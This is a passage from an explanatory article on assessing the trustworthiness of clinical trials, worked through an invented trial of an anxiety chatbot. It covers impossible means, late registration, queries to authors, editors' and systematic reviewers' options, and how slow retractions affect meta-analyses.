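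Take an invented trial of a chatbot for anxiety. Researchers randomise 64 people, 32 to the chatbot and 32 to a control arm. The primary outcome is a whole-number anxiety score after eight weeks. A reviewer finds four things:

1. The abstract reports 64 participants, but the results table covers only 58. According to the flow diagram, four people in the chatbot arm and two in the control arm did not complete the final questionnaire.
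2. The mean final score in the chatbot arm is 7.45. Whole-number scores from 28 people can't have this mean, and neither can scores from all 32.
3. The researchers registered the trial 24 days after the first participant enrolled. The registered primary outcome matches the paper.
4. The paper says only that the control arm received "usual support".

| Finding | Completeness | Risk of bias | Trustworthiness |
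| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 randomised, 58 analysed | Adequate, since the diagram explains the gap | Possible, if people left because they felt worse | No concern |
| Impossible mean | The paper may not say whom the mean covers | None known yet | Some concern until the authors explain it |
| Registration 24 days late | Adequate, if the paper gives the date | Little, since no eight-week scores existed yet | Minor concern |
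| "Usual support" | Inadequate | Hard to judge without knowing what each arm received | No concern |

The first finding needs no explanation from the authors, but it still affects the risk of bias. Four of the 32 people in the chatbot arm (12.5%) dropped out, and if they left because the chatbot upset them, the results from the remaining 28 will make it look better than it is.

The vague control arm is probably the biggest obstacle to using the result, but it has no bearing on whether the trial took place.

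Only the impossible mean gives reason to doubt the data, and it could have an ordinary explanation. Using INSPECT-SR, a reasonable reviewer might choose "some concerns" for the results domain and either "no concerns" or "some concerns" for conduct. The overall rating would be "some concerns".

Other tools would treat the same trial differently. A reviewer using the Research Integrity Assessment would exclude it for late registration and would not go on to assess the impossible mean. With TRACT, late registration would be a major concern on only one of 19 items, well short of a majority.

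The rating should become more severe if more problems appear, such as impossible means in both arms and at several time points.

### Asking the authors

A good query states what the paper reports, shows the calculation and asks for a fact:

> The results table gives a mean anxiety score of 7.45 for the 28 people in the chatbot arm at eight weeks. If every score is a whole number, the closest possible means for 28 people are 7.43 and 7.46. How many people does this mean cover, and how did you calculate it? What did "usual support" include, and how many control participants received each part of it? Why did you register the trial 24 days after the first participant enrolled?

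The query doesn't mention fabrication because one impossible mean can't establish it. It also doesn't suggest an answer. A mean of 7.45 is possible for 29 people, but asking "Did you include a 29th participant?" would make it easy to say yes.

The reviewer can then test the reply. Suppose the authors say they swapped two digits and the mean should be 7.54. That mean is possible for 28 people, because 211 divided by 28 rounds to 7.54. If the control arm's mean is 9.60, the difference between the arms should be 2.06 rather than 2.15. If the paper already reports 2.06, that supports the authors' account.

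Replies are uncommon but often helpful. Weibel and colleagues sent 165 queries about COVID-19 trials and received 35 replies. They then moved 28 trials from "awaiting classification" to "no concern" on the point they had queried. They estimate that settling a doubtful case took two to three times as long as the original assessment.

If the explanation is missing or unconvincing, the next step is to request data. The authors may grant a small request more readily than a large one. In this example, a list of the 28 final scores, without names or other details, would show whether the mean is right. If the doubts are wider, an editor can ask for the full de-identified dataset.

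Reviewers with patient-level data can find many problems that are not visible in the paper. Mol and colleagues cite an analysis by Carlisle, who used such data to assess trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*. Carlisle judged that 44% contained false data and that 26% were entirely fabricated. These rates come from a single journal and may not apply elsewhere. Wilkinson and colleagues are developing INSPECT-IPD, an extension of their tool for reviewers who have such data.

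Authors may have good reasons not to share data, such as consent forms that promised confidentiality. An editor can then ask whether the authors' institution or an independent statistician could check the figures.

### What each person can do next

A peer reviewer can recommend that the editor delay a decision until the authors have answered the reviewer's questions. In a confidential note, the reviewer can say which question bears on whether the trial can be trusted, so that the editor doesn't mistake it for a routine request for more detail. For the invented trial, a fuller description of the control arm and a satisfactory answer about the mean would be enough to proceed.

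Editors have more power than anyone else outside the research team. They can make publication conditional on seeing the data or the ethics approval, and they can contact the researchers' institution, as the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* did with the university in the tai chi case. They can also correct a published paper, attach an expression of concern to it or retract it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has guidelines for such investigations. Wilkinson and colleagues plan a version of their tool for editors, called INSPECT-JR.

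Systematic reviewers should apply the same checks to every eligible trial, not only to those with surprising results. Otherwise, they could remove trials because they dislike the findings. Wilkinson and colleagues advise excluding trials with serious concerns and running a sensitivity analysis for those with some concerns.

Suppose the chatbot trial found a reduction in anxiety of 0.55 standard deviations, and three other trials that raise no concerns have a pooled effect of 0.18 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.35). Adding the doubtful trial changes the pooled effect to 0.22 (0.06 to 0.38). The conclusion is much the same either way, so the reviewers can report both results. If the benefit appeared only when the doubtful trial was included, they should say so prominently and avoid a firm conclusion.

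Cochrane's policy is stricter about trials it regards as problematic. According to a summary in slides on the National Academies website, reviewers should exclude retracted studies, and should also exclude problematic ones unless they can resolve the problems. Cochrane's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity* adds that reviewers should contact the study's authors first. If that doesn't resolve the matter, they can raise it with someone who has the power to investigate.

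Concerns about a published trial usually go to the journal, and Cochrane provides templates for these letters. A useful letter is worded as neutrally as the query to the authors and includes the calculations, the registry versions with their dates, and any reply. It asks the editor to investigate, without speculating about intent.

A reader with only the published paper can also write to the authors or the journal, but doesn't have to wait for an answer before deciding what to do. A clinic considering the chatbot could look for another trial with a well-described control group. It would need another trial anyway, because the 64 people in this one are too few to show much about rare harms.

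### Slow retractions and their effect on reviews

A letter to a journal may take years to have any effect. The complaint about the Fetal Pillow trial, for example, led to a retraction after more than three years. Cochrane's *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) cites two broader studies, both now old. One covered all retractions listed in PubMed up to May 2012, which came an average of 33 months after publication. The slowest took more than 25 years. In the other, on obstetrics and gynaecology, the median was two years. Neither study could include unreliable papers that journals never retracted.

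In the meantime, other researchers may use the trial's results. The VITALITY study by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), which Wilkinson and colleagues summarise, identified 847 systematic reviews that included at least one retracted trial in a meta-analysis. Excluding the retracted trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and its direction in just over 8%. Removing a trial nearly always changes the average slightly, so the 16% presumably counts only larger changes. Wilkinson and colleagues think these figures underestimate the problem, because many unreliable trials have not been retracted.

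The percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, and the direction of the effect did not change in most of these. Weibel and colleagues also found that removing doubtful trials mainly made results less certain. When they restricted 20 meta-analyses to trials that had passed their assessment, the interpretation stayed the same in 11. In most of the other nine, the estimate became less precise or no trials remained.

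A retraction doesn't automatically correct the reviews that used the trial. Cochrane now tags retracted studies in its database of trials and is matching them to its published reviews. It adds a note to each affected review while the review's authors work out whether the conclusions still hold. They can't just delete the trial and republish, because a new publication date would wrongly suggest that they had also searched for newer evidence.

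Cochrane may retract a review if its conclusions no longer hold. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine significant impact* quotes COPE's advice that editors should retract a review when retracted studies have made them lose confidence in its results. Cochrane has set no threshold because the people it consulted could not agree on one. Some thought it was enough for 15% of the data to come from a retracted study, others wanted more than 50%, and others thought this should rarely be a reason to retract a review.
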